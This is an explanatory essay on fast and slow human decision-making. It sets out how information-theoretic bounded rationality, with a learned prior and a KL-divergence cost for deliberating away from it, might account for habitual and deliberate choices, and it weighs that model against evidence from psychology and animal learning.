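# Fast and slow human choice and the theory of learned priors with costly deliberation

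## What are the fast and slow processes, and on what time scales do they run?

People make some choices quickly, by habit, and others slowly, by thinking through the consequences. Someone who has just moved house can work out a new route home from work and follow it. But when distracted by a conversation or the radio, the same driver may take the old turn toward their previous home. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe this wrong turn as a typical habit, one that formed through repetition, worked well in the past, and takes over when the driver's attention is elsewhere.

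Many accounts of fast and slow choice give each its own mechanism. Research on bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power, offers an alternative. A decision-maker begins every choice with a learned tendency to act in certain ways, and each departure from that tendency takes thinking. Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, suggested that a model of this kind might describe human decisions on a fast and a slow time scale. They ran the model in computer simulations and did not test it on people. Judging their suggestion requires knowing which human processes count as fast and which as slow, and researchers have drawn that line in at least three places.

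### Three divisions of choice

The idea of two kinds of thinking goes back at least to antiquity, as *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* notes, and has been prominent in psychology since the 1960s. Güss and Powell (2026) still count it among the field's most influential theories.

Research on attention produced the division between automatic and controlled action. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) trained four people to search for letters. Before each trial, a participant memorised four consonants. The participant then watched twenty two-letter displays, each lasting a fifth of a second, and responded on seeing one of the four. The targets always came from one set of consonants and the other letters from another. At the start, participants caught just over half the targets and reported rehearsing the list hard on every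 trial. After 1,500 trials, they caught about 90 per cent, their average reaction time had dropped from about 770 to about 670 milliseconds, and the rehearsing had faded. Shiffrin and Schneider later swapped the two sets, so that the old targets became letters to ignore. Although participants were told about the swap, their performance fell well below the level of their first, untrained trials. They needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90 per cent after the swap, compared with about 900 originally.

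In this tradition, automatic processing is fast, takes little effort and hardly slows when there are more items to search, while controlled processing is slower, takes effort and slows further with each added item. Practice alone does not make controlled processing automatic, because automatic processing develops only where the same stimulus consistently requires the same response. *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention* (Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, 1982) reviews studies in which a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. In one of them, participants needed 36.8 milliseconds per memorised item during the first five days and 36.0 during days 26 to 30, so a month of practice barely reduced the time per item.

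Researchers on animal learning classify choices by what the animal is acting for, regardless of how fast it chooses. Edward Thorndike argued that reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response, but that the reward itself is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn something closer to a map. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces present research back to this disagreement and the experiments it prompted. In one classic experiment, rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to a reward faster than rats new to the maze.

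Goal-directed control means choosing an action based on the current value of its expected outcome. Dolan and Dayan require that the behaviour reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and that the animal want that outcome when it chooses. A habit is a learned tendency to act that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

Goal-directed and habitual lever pressing look the same, so investigators began in the 1980s to distinguish them by outcome devaluation, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then devalues the food by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts the presses, giving no food, so that the rat can rely only on its earlier learning. A goal-directed rat presses less, while a habitual rat keeps pressing. Drummond and Niv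 describe the standard result that rats press less after moderate training (for example, four daily sessions) but keep pressing after extensive training (fifteen).

In this test, a drop in pressing is positive evidence of goal-directed control, but continued pressing shows only that no drop occurred. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that researchers have no comparable criterion for positively identifying a habit.

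The best-known division concerns judgment. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) separated intuition from reasoning and called them System 1 and System 2, labels he took from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow, effortful and flexible. Much of the evidence consists of errors. For example, the psychologist Shane Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks of ten cents. The answer is five cents, but 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong.

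These divisions differ, so a process on the "fast" side of one may not be on the same side of another. The ten-cent answer comes at once, but it is not a habit in the animal-learning sense, because nobody acquired it through years of reward for saying "ten cents". It also depends on a goal. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relates an observation by the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh that people cannot stop the answer from coming to mind, but that it comes only to those who intend to solve the puzzle. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants were trying to find the targets the whole time their search was becoming automatic, and no one checked whether they would have kept responding once the targets stopped mattering. A devaluation experiment measures lever presses per minute, which gives little information about how long the rat takes over each decision.

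Evans and Stanovich, two of the main defenders of the distinction, reject speed as its definition in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They define deliberate thinking as thinking that requires working memory (the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about) and lets people reason about imagined situations. Intuitive thinking is usually fast, but they consider it a fallacy that fast thinking must be intuitive. They have also stopped using the name System 1 because it suggests a single system when there are many, including habits. Researchers still dispute whether intuitive and deliberate thinking differ in kind or only in degree. Most behaviour mixes the two, and Schneider and colleagues thought it would be hard to find any task that people carry out using only one of them.

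### Stored values and computed values

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, by Daw, Niv and Dayan, presents a computational model of the division between habits and goal-directed actions. The model is based on reinforcement learning, the theory of how a person, animal or machine can learn from reward which actions to choose.

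Model-free learning keeps one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After acting, the learner adds the reward it has just received to the stored value of the situation it has reached. The difference between this sum and the old estimate is the prediction error, and the learner moves the estimate part of the way towards the sum. To choose an action, the learner looks up the highest number, which takes almost no work. But because each number is only a total, the learner can't tell from it which rewards were included or what route led to them. A driver who relied only on such numbers could hear on the radio that the road ahead was closed and still take it, because the number for that road would fall only after the driver had run into the closure, perhaps several times.

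Model-based learning stores a map of what leads to what. At the moment of choice, it computes an action's value by following the possible sequences of events through the map. News of the closed road changes the map, and the next computation gives a different route. Working through these branching sequences takes time and memory, and errors build up with every step.

This explains the devaluation results. Making the food worthless lowers a computed number but not a stored one, so a model-based rat stops pressing and a model-free rat continues. Researchers therefore associate habit with model-free learning and goal-directed control with model-based learning. The terms still differ in meaning, since "habit" refers to a pattern in behaviour and "model-free" to a way of computing that might produce it.

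### Decision time and learning time

"Fast" and "slow" can refer to decision time or learning time. Decision time is the milliseconds or seconds a person spends on one choice. Learning time is the series of many choices over which a habit, or a prior, forms. A habitual response is quick to make but slow to learn. For example, a driver who has just moved house takes the turn toward the old home without pausing, but only after many evenings of driving that way. Working out the new route may take a minute, but the driver can do it on the first evening after the move.

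Schneider and colleagues define the two processes by how fast they run and how much training they need. Automatic processing is fast but needs extensive and consistent training, while controlled processing is slow but needs little or no training. Their examples are handling a fork at dinner, which is automatic, and holding a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it, which is controlled. Kahneman also lists "slow-learning" among the properties of the fast System 1.

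The speed of learning depends on the task. The letter search took 900 trials over three days. Everyday habits take longer. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health behaviours such as flossing, exercise and diet, four of which reported how long a habit took to form. Two gave medians of 59 and 66 days. A study of daily stretching gave means of 106 days for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. These figures are uncertain because they rest on people's own ratings of how automatic an action has become, and because only 23 per cent of participants in the study with the 59-day median reached the threshold for a habit.

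Laboratory attempts to observe people shifting from goal-directed to habitual behaviour have mostly failed. Tricomi and colleagues found that participants kept working for a devalued food after three days of training but not after one, but three later studies did not replicate the finding. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried again with 107 students and a stronger devaluation, in which one of two rewards became a loss of money. Training time made no difference, and most participants behaved in a goal-directed way. The devaluation tended to have worked less well on the participants who looked habitual, which suggests that some of them still wanted the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three more experiments, in which people with three days of training cut back as readily as people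 with less training when pressing a key no longer earned rewards.

Three days is short compared with the two months of the questionnaire studies, so these failures do not refute slow habit learning. But they do mean that the evidence for slow learning of habits in the strict sense comes more from rats than from people. Even in rats, the number of repetitions may not be the cause. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson argued that a habit forms when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, and that long training leads to this state.

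A driver new to the city has no map to plan with, and in the model of Daw and colleagues the planner starts with no more knowledge than the store of values. The planner adapts faster because one new fact can change the computed value of every action at once. In the store of values, the effect of that fact spreads back from each situation to the one before it, over repeated experience.

| | Decision time (one choice) | Learning time (many choices) |
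|---|---|---|
| **Habitual response** | Fast: the old turn comes without a pause | Slow: hundreds of trials in the laboratory, weeks or months in daily life |
| **Deliberate response** | Slow: the driver compares routes before turning | Fast: news of a closed road can change the very next choice |

In Grau-Moya and Braun's model, the slow process is the updating of the prior over many choices, which belongs in the top right cell. The other process is deliberation, in which a decision-maker with a fixed prior works out what to do in the current situation. Deliberation is fast compared with updating the prior, whereas everyday usage calls habit fast and deliberation slow. Neither usage is wrong, but Kahneman's System 2 corresponds to the model's fast process, not its slow one.

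### A starting point and a price for leaving it

In standard decision theory, a person compares every possible action and takes the best. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, offered a different model in 1955. As Kahneman summarises it, Simon replaced maximising with satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Grau-Moya and Braun keep maximising but add a penalty for the deliberation it takes. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw give a good reason for such a penalty in *Deciding How To Decide*. They argue that attention and time spent on one decision can't be used for anything else, so careful choice is worthwhile only when the better outcome makes up for the loss.

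In the model, *utility* is a number for how good an action is in a given situation. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *prior*, or default policy, is the set of action probabilities a decision-maker starts with, before processing the present situation. The *posterior policy* is the set of probabilities after deliberation about that situation.

Suppose that years of commuting have given the driver a 95 per cent prior probability of turning left at a certain junction. Tonight home is to the right, so turning right has the higher utility. Some thought might shift the probabilities to a posterior policy of 10 per cent left and 90 per cent right. In the model, this shift requires attention, and a greater distance between the two sets of probabilities requires more. A driver with no attention to spare turns left 95 times in 100. Unlike the stored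 values of model-free learning, the prior records how likely the driver is to take an action, not how good the action has been.

On this account, a single process produces both the quick wrong turn and the slow right one, with more or less deliberation. The theory would then need neither a separate habit system nor a process to decide which system acts. To show that one learned prior and one cost of departing from it can produce both kinds of choice, it would still have to explain why a prior takes so long to change and why an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it does not want.

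## How can an information cost make some choices fast and others slow?

For a single decision, the model holds the prior fixed and assigns a cost to moving away from it, so the distance moved needs a unit.

### Measuring a change of policy

That unit comes from relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. Write p₀(a) for the prior probability of an action a, and p(a) for its posterior probability. Then

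$$D(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

Relative entropy is the average, weighted by the actions' posterior probabilities, of the logarithm of the factor by which deliberation changed each action's probability. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and natural logarithms give nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Relative entropy is zero if deliberation changed nothing, and positive otherwise. For the driver who went from a 95 per cent chance of turning left to a 90 per cent chance of turning right, it is 3.4 bits.

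The measure depends on direction. Going from even odds to 90:10 takes 0.53 bits, but going back takes 0.74. An action with a prior probability of zero can never be chosen, because the distance to any policy that includes it is infinite. In the theory, every action a person might ever take must therefore have a prior probability above zero.

### The trade-off and its solution

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, set out the theory at length. Their decision-maker adopts the posterior policy that maximises

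$$F(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The first term is the expected utility. The second is the distance from the prior, in nats, multiplied by 1/β, which converts nats into units of utility. The whole quantity is called *free energy*, a term from physics.

The solution takes a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, and a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximising under a constraint, takes care of that. At the maximum, a small change in any p(a) makes no difference, so for every action

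$$U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

Rearranging shows that ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) equals βU(a) plus a constant that is the same for all actions. Taking exponentials gives

$$p(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}p_0(a')\,e^{\beta U(a')}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. There is only one such maximum, because relative entropy is strictly convex, as *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) points out in its own version of the derivation. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, with exp(β × utility) in the place of the evidence.

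Suppose the prior probability is 0.9 for action A and 0.1 for action B, but in the present situation B is right, with a utility of 1 compared with 0 for A. The prior odds on B are 1 to 9, and deliberation multiplies them by exp(β). At β = 0 the multiplier is 1, so the decision-maker still chooses B one time in ten. At β = 2 the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the probability of B to 0.45 and puts the choice probabilities 0.59 bits from the prior. At β = 5 the probability of B is 0.94 and the distance is 2.8 bits. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 and the distance approaches 3.3 bits.

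At β = 2, someone who can see that B is better still does best to stop deliberating when the probability of choosing B reaches 0.45. Stopping there brings an expected utility of 0.45 at a cost of 0.20, for a net of 0.25. Certainty would bring a utility of 1 but cost 1.15, which is worse than not deliberating at all and getting 0.1 on average. The cost climbs this quickly because each step away from the prior requires more information than the last. The first 35 percentage points require about 0.017 bits each, the next 49 about 0.045 each, and the final six about 0.087 each.

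*Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) describes the two extremes as pure habit at β = 0 and the perfect optimiser of economics textbooks at infinite β. "Habit" here means acting on the prior.

### A budget or a price

There are two ways to read β. Grau-Moya and Braun limit how many bits the decision-maker can move from the prior, and the decision-maker does as well as possible within that limit. The Lagrange multiplier for the limit is 1/β. The other reading sets no limit but subtracts 1/β units of utility for each nat moved from the prior. For a single decision, the two readings are interchangeable. In the example, a limit of 0.59 bits leads to the same choice probabilities as subtracting half a unit of utility per nat.

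A price and a budget give different results across several decisions. Suppose that tomorrow A is right. At the same price, the decision-maker now chooses A with probability 0.985 and uses only 0.09 bits. With a budget of 0.59 bits for each decision, the same person could become certain of A using 0.15 bits and would leave the rest unused. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, place the limit on the average over all situations, so a single β again applies to all of them. In that version, people save their thinking for situations in which the prior is wrong, which is closer to what the theory needs to explain fast and slow choice.

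Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and utility, so doubling the stakes has the same effect as doubling β. An experimenter therefore can't tell from choices alone whether someone cares more about the outcome or finds thinking easier. The meaning of β also varies between papers. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) uses β for the information penalty itself, so β = 0 there means that using information carries no penalty.

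### Deliberation as repeated drawing

Nothing so far takes any time. The formula gives the right probabilities without a way of reaching them, and computing Z directly would mean evaluating every possible action, the very labour that a bounded decision-maker has to avoid. Ortega and colleagues observe that the decision-maker never needs the probabilities. To act, it is enough to draw one action from the posterior policy, and a standard statistical method called rejection sampling does that:

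1. Draw an action from the prior. (Psychologically, an action comes to mind, and familiar actions come to mind most often.)
2. Evaluate its utility U(a), and accept it with probability exp(β(U(a) − T)), where T is an *aspiration level* at least as high as the utility of the best action.
3. If the action fails, draw again.

On each draw, the chance of drawing action a and accepting it is p₀(a) × exp(β(U(a) − T)). This is proportional to p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)), so the accepted actions follow the posterior policy.

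Suppose β = 2 and the aspiration level is 1. When B is right, the decision-maker accepts B whenever it is drawn and accepts A with probability exp(−2), or 0.135. Each draw then ends the search with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.22, so the search takes 4.5 draws on average. When A is right, each draw ends the search with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.91, so the search takes 1.1 draws on average. The prior, the unit cost of information and the procedure are the same in both cases, but the search takes about four times as many draws when B is right.

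| β | Probability of B when B is right | Distance from prior (bits) | Average draws when B is right | Average draws when A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 2.8 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.1 |

If draws take time, a choice can be fast for two reasons. The prior may already favour the right action, as on evenings when the old turn led home, and the choice is then usually right. Or β may be low, as when the driver is absorbed in a conversation and takes the first turn that comes to mind, which is right only if the prior happens to suit the situation. Choices are slow when β is high and the prior favours the wrong action. The sampler needs 18 draws on average to raise the driver's chance of turning right from 5 to 90 per cent, but little more than one on an evening when left is correct.

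The model predicts that a stronger prior is both harder and slower to overcome. If the prior probability of B were 0.01 instead of 0.1, then at β = 5 the decision-maker would choose B 60 per cent of the time instead of 94 per cent, and would need 60 draws instead of 9.4.

The number of draws is statistically independent of the action the search ends on. At β = 2 with B right, searches take 4.5 draws on average whether they end on A or B. The theory therefore predicts that wrong choices are no quicker than right ones in the same situation, as long as β stays the same. It can explain a quick wrong turn and a slow right one at the same junction only if β was lower on the evening of the mistake.

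### Why bits cost draws

The link between relative entropy and the number of draws is a proof, and a short one. For the posterior policy, ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) equals βU(a) − ln Z. Averaging over actions gives

$$D(p\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U]-\ln Z$$

where E[U] is the expected utility under the posterior policy. The chance that any one draw ends the search is Z/exp(βT), so the expected number of draws is exp(βT)/Z, and its logarithm is βT − ln Z. The aspiration level T is at least as high as the best utility, which is at least as high as the average utility. So the logarithm of the expected number of draws is never smaller than the relative entropy, and

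$$\text{expected draws}\;\ge\;e^{D(p\,\|\,p_0)}$$

with D in nats. Grau-Moya and Braun use this inequality to connect the abstract cost with the work of sampling. Each additional bit doubles the minimum number of draws.

The bound is only a minimum, and in the example it can be well below the number of draws the sampler needs. At β = 2 with B right, the bound is 1.5 draws and the sampler needs 4.5. At β = 5, the bound is 7.1 and the sampler needs 9.4. The number needed is exp(β(T − E[U])) times the bound, so the bound is loose when the decision-maker often settles for something well below the aspiration level.

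Setting the aspiration level T too high also wastes draws. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 at β = 2 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but increases the average number of draws from 4.5 to 12. Lowering T to 0.5 (and accepting anything that exceeds it) cuts the average to 2.3 draws, but the decision-maker then chooses B only 23 per cent of the time, the same as with β = 1. Ortega and colleagues exclude aspiration levels below the best utility, because the accepted actions would no longer follow the intended posterior policy. The decision-maker must therefore know how good the best action is before knowing which action it is. This is easy in an experiment with a fixed maximum reward, but people seldom know the maximum in advance outside the laboratory.

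### How literally to take the sampler

Sampling is inefficient with two actions. Evaluating both and picking the better one takes two steps, while the sampler takes 4.5 draws on average at β = 2 and still ends on the wrong action more than half the time. Its advantage appears when there are too many options to evaluate one by one. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options with a uniform prior. The sampler's effort depended on β and on the distribution of good actions among the options, but not on the number of options. Likewise, in the example, dividing A into nine equally bad variants with a prior probability of 0.1 each would leave the number of draws unchanged. Sampling is therefore a better model of how people answer an open question, such as what to cook tonight, than of how they choose between two keys, although experimenters mostly study the second kind of choice.

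The sampler helps answer an old objection to optimising under constraints. If thinking uses resources, then working out how much to think uses resources too, and so does working out how much to think about that, without end. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reply that the decision-maker need not reason about the constraint. Someone who draws and accepts actions in this way never calculates Z, a relative entropy or a free energy, but their choice probabilities are still the ones that maximise F. However, something must still set β and the aspiration level, which the sampler takes as given.

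The same choice probabilities can also come with very different timing. Ortega and Braun discuss a person who draws numbered balls from an urn, keeps track of the highest number, and stops after a fixed number of draws. They show that the number of draws plays much the same role as β. In the example, a person who takes the best of six draws from the prior chooses B 47 per cent of the time when B is right, close to the rejection sampler's 45 per cent at β = 2. But this person always makes six draws, so a choice that agrees with the prior is no faster than one that goes against it. Whether an information cost makes some choices fast and others slow therefore depends on the stopping rule, which the free-energy objective does not specify.

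Even with rejection sampling, more draws need not take more time. Ortega and colleagues note that a decision-maker could make many draws in parallel and return any accepted action, so 4.5 draws might take no longer than one. Wu and Sims don't use a sampler and instead set reaction time equal to a baseline plus a constant times the relative entropy. In their simulations, artificial agents cross a grid with holes or a cliff edge, and the predicted reaction times are longest where a wrong step would have serious consequences. Wu and Sims chose both timing constants arbitrarily and did not compare their results with human data. Their rule also gives a different pattern of reaction times from one based on the number of draws, because raising β from 2 to 5 in the example multiplies the relative entropy by 4.8 but the number of draws by only 2.1. Researchers could in principle use measured reaction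 times to tell the two apart.

### The argument from thermodynamics

So far the cost term has been an assumption. Ortega and Braun derive it. They start with a single gas molecule moving freely in a box. A piston pushes the molecule into a smaller part of the box while the surroundings keep the temperature constant. Each halving of the space takes the same amount of work, so confining the molecule to a fraction p of the original space takes work proportional to −log p. Each halving also answers one yes-or-no question about where the molecule is, which is one bit of information. This correspondence between information and energy is known as Landauer's principle.

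A coin can also store a bit by lying heads up, a door by standing open, and a train by facing north. Turning a train to face north takes far more work than confining a molecule, so Ortega and Braun give each device its own conversion factor between bits and energy, but use the same logarithm for all of them.

In their general derivation, which does not involve a gas, Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, that less probable events cost more, and that a change made in two steps costs the same as one made all at once. Only a cost of −(1/β) × log(probability) meets all three conditions. They then treat a decision as a physical change of state. The prior is the initial state, new utilities act on the system like a new force, and the posterior policy is the state it settles into. The expected gain minus the cost of the change has the same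 form as a difference in free energy, which in physics is the part of a system's energy that can do work.

The three conditions together imply the logarithm, and with it the exponential choice rule. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, confirm that the condition about steps singles out relative entropy from the many possible measures of how much uncertainty a decision removes. But whether human effort adds up across steps as that condition requires is an empirical question, which facts about gases can't settle. Ortega himself, in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026), now treats relative entropy as one cost among a family of alternatives.

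Physics also does not determine the size of the information cost. The minimum work needed to fix one bit at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while a human brain uses roughly 20 joules every second. If people find it hard to move three bits from a prior, the physical minimum does not explain why. The conversion factor for a brain would have to come from how brains compute, which the derivation does not address. Bhandari notes that the theory uses the mathematical form of thermodynamics without assuming a literal temperature.

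Gottwald and Braun, who have done much to develop the theory, point out that the cost depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, not on the route between them. It can represent one resource, such as time, when only that resource varies. When time, memory and energy all vary, it does not specify how to weigh them against each other. They conclude that free energy sets a standard for how well a limited decision-maker could do, but does not, in general, describe a mechanism.

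Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues (2023) tested a further prediction from physics in *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning*. Ten people used a hidden handle to steer a cursor to a target while the angle between hand and cursor kept changing, in 20 repeated cycles. Jarzynski's equality, a result from statistical physics, predicts that a certain average of the errors imposed by these changes should equal 1. The confidence intervals of eight participants included 1. When the researchers shuffled the order of the responses, that number fell to two or three on average, so the test can distinguish real responses from shuffled ones. But it is a weak test, since one participant's interval ran from 0.03 to 138, and such data can't support the word "govern" in the title.

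A closer fit would not have shown that learning is a thermodynamic process either. *Jarzyski's Equality and Crooks' Fluctuation Theorem for General Markov Chains* derives the same equality without physical assumptions, using only the mathematics of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. The participants also adjusted a movement over many trials, and the model had no learned prior, so the experiment does not show whether people deliberating over a single choice incur a cost proportional to the number of bits of information they process.

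## How is the prior learned, and why does it change slowly?

The theory so far does not explain why the driver at the junction started with a 95 per cent prior probability of turning left. An explanation requires a situation that varies. The driver should turn left on some evenings and right on others, but brings the same prior to all of them. One prior then works best on average.

### The best prior is an average

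Write ρ(s) for how often situation s comes up, U(s,a) for the utility of action a in that situation, and p(a|s) for the posterior policy there. Averaged over situations, the quantity to maximise is

$$J=\sum_s \rho(s)\left[\sum_a p(a|s)\,U(s,a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,D\big(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,p_0\big)\right]$$

Suppose for a moment that the posterior policies are fixed. The prior then affects only the cost. The cheapest prior is the average of the posterior policies, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

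$$\bar p(a)=\sum_s \rho(s)\,p(a|s)$$

The proof rests on an identity that holds for any candidate prior q:

$$\sum_s\rho(s)\,D\big(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,q\big)=\sum_s\rho(s)\,D\big(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\bar p\big)+D(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term is the extra cost of starting from the wrong prior. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals the average. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give this result as a lemma, and Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, apply it to decisions. The best prior probability of an action is therefore how often the decision-maker ends up taking it.

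With this prior, the average relative entropy becomes the mutual information between situations and actions, which is called the policy complexity. It measures how much an observer would learn about the action by being told the situation. A person who acts the same way in every situation has a policy complexity of zero, even if the action is unusual. The objective is then expected utility minus 1/β times the policy complexity.

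Engineers studied this problem in rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, long before anyone applied it to choice. In lossy compression, a sender has too few bits to describe a signal exactly and wants the description with the least error. In the theory of choice, the situation is the signal, the action is the compressed description, lost utility is the error (the "distortion"), and policy complexity is the number of bits (the "rate"). A decision-maker with few bits has to treat different situations alike.

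The analogy is limited because Shannon's minimum applies to long runs of signals that the sender encodes together. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, considers a sender who encodes fair coin flips two at a time, using one bit per pair. The best such code uses half a bit per flip and gets a quarter of the flips wrong, whereas codes for very long runs could reach the same error rate with less than 0.2 bits per flip. People usually have to act on each situation as it comes, so policy complexity is a lower limit on the information they need, and they could need much more.

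### Two situations, one prior

Suppose action A is right in 80 per cent of situations and action B in the other 20 per cent. The right action has a utility of 1 and the wrong one a utility of 0. This is Krishnamachari's problem of compressing a biased coin, with actions in place of descriptions. By his formula, the best prior probability of B is (0.2 − D)/(1 − 2D), where D = 1/(1 + exp(β)), or zero if that fraction is negative.

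| β | Best prior on A | Chance of choosing A when A is right | Chance of choosing B when B is right | Bits when A is right | Bits when B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.39 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 2.3 |

For β up to ln 4, or about 1.39, the best prior puts all its probability on A, and the decision-maker always chooses A. This earns 0.8 on average and requires no information. Moving a little probability to B would help in the rare situation but hurt in the common one. The net effect is positive only when exp(β) exceeds 4, the odds of the common situation against the rare one. If B were right only one time in ten, β would have to exceed ln 9, or about 2.2, before the best prior gave B any probability.

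At β = 2, the best prior on A is 0.89. The common situation then takes 0.09 bits of deliberation and the rare one 0.60, more than six times as much. The prior exaggerates the regularities of the world, since B is right 20 per cent of the time but has a prior probability of only 11 per cent. As β grows, the prior approaches the true frequencies.

The best prior can also favour an action that is not the best in any situation. Genewein and colleagues simulated a shop that recommends a second product to each customer. A specific match, such as a sleeve for a laptop, had a utility of 3 for one purchase and zero for all others. The best-seller in a category had a utility of 2.2 for every purchase in that category. At β = 1.3, the shop recommended category best-sellers for all but three of the thirteen purchases. As the researchers raised β, the recommendations became more specific in sudden jumps,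 and the set of recommended products stayed the same for long stretches between jumps.

### Calculating the prior

The best prior depends on the posterior policies, which themselves depend on the prior. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972, gets round this circle by repeating two steps:

1. Hold the prior fixed and calculate the posterior policy for every situation, by multiplying each action's prior probability by exp(β × utility) and rescaling.
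2. Hold the posterior policies fixed and replace the prior with their average.

Neither step can lower J, and Tishby and colleagues note that repeating the steps converges to a single best solution. In the example at β = 2, a prior on A that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.73, 0.81 and 0.85 in the first three rounds and settles at 0.89.

The algorithm is a poor model of a mental process. The decision-maker would need to know the utility of every action in every situation and how often each situation occurs, and would have to go through every action and situation in each round. For these reasons, Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, reject it as a model of how people learn. So do Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, whose experiments test the theory on people.

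The algorithm's rounds are steps in a calculation and require no new experience. Someone who knew the frequencies and utilities could calculate the best prior quickly, without making any choices. So the theory of the best prior does not imply that priors change slowly, and the slowness has to come from how a decision-maker learns.

### Learning from one's own choices

Grau-Moya and Braun replaced the calculation with a rule that uses one choice at a time. Each action has a parameter θ, and its prior probability is proportional to exp(θ). (One action serves as a reference, and its parameter stays at zero.) The learning rate α sets the size of the changes. The rule works as follows:

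1. A situation comes up.
2. The decision-maker draws actions from the prior until one passes the acceptance test of the rejection sampler, and takes that action.
3. The parameter of the chosen action rises by (α/β) × (1 − its prior probability). The parameter of every other action falls by (α/β) × its own prior probability.
4. The new parameters give a slightly different prior, which the decision-maker brings to the next situation.

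The decision-maker becomes a little more likely to propose whatever it has just done. Utility matters directly only in the second step, where better actions are more likely to pass the test, so it affects the third step only indirectly.

It may seem odd that copying one's own choices leads to the best prior, but the mathematics is short. With the posterior policies at their best for the current prior, the objective reduces to

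$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_s\rho(s)\,\ln Z_\theta(s)$$

and its slope is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_s\rho(s)\sum_a p_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla\ln p_\theta(a)$$

The slope is an average over the situations that come up and the actions the decision-maker accepts in them, so one situation and one accepted action give a random estimate of it. A single update may go the wrong way, but the updates go uphill on average, and the prior stops drifting when it matches the frequencies of the chosen actions. The rule also works for a continuous range of actions, such as the angles of a steering wheel, where the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does not directly apply.

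Grau-Moya and Braun tested the rule in a simulation with ten actions and five situations. They drew the utility of each action in each situation at random between 0 and 1, and set α to 0.05. The learned prior approached the one that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives. As the prior improved, average utility rose and the average number of draws per decision fell. Decision-makers with a higher β needed more draws and took longer to converge. Their final priors were spread over the actions that were best in at least one situation, while the priors of decision-makers with a low β were concentrated on a few actions that did fairly well in every situation.

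The proposal has two time scales, one for choosing an action and one for updating the prior. Both processes run at every decision, since the prior updates after each accepted action. Updating is slow only because each change is small. With two actions, α = 0.05 and β = 2, choosing A once raises its prior probability from 0.500 to 0.503.

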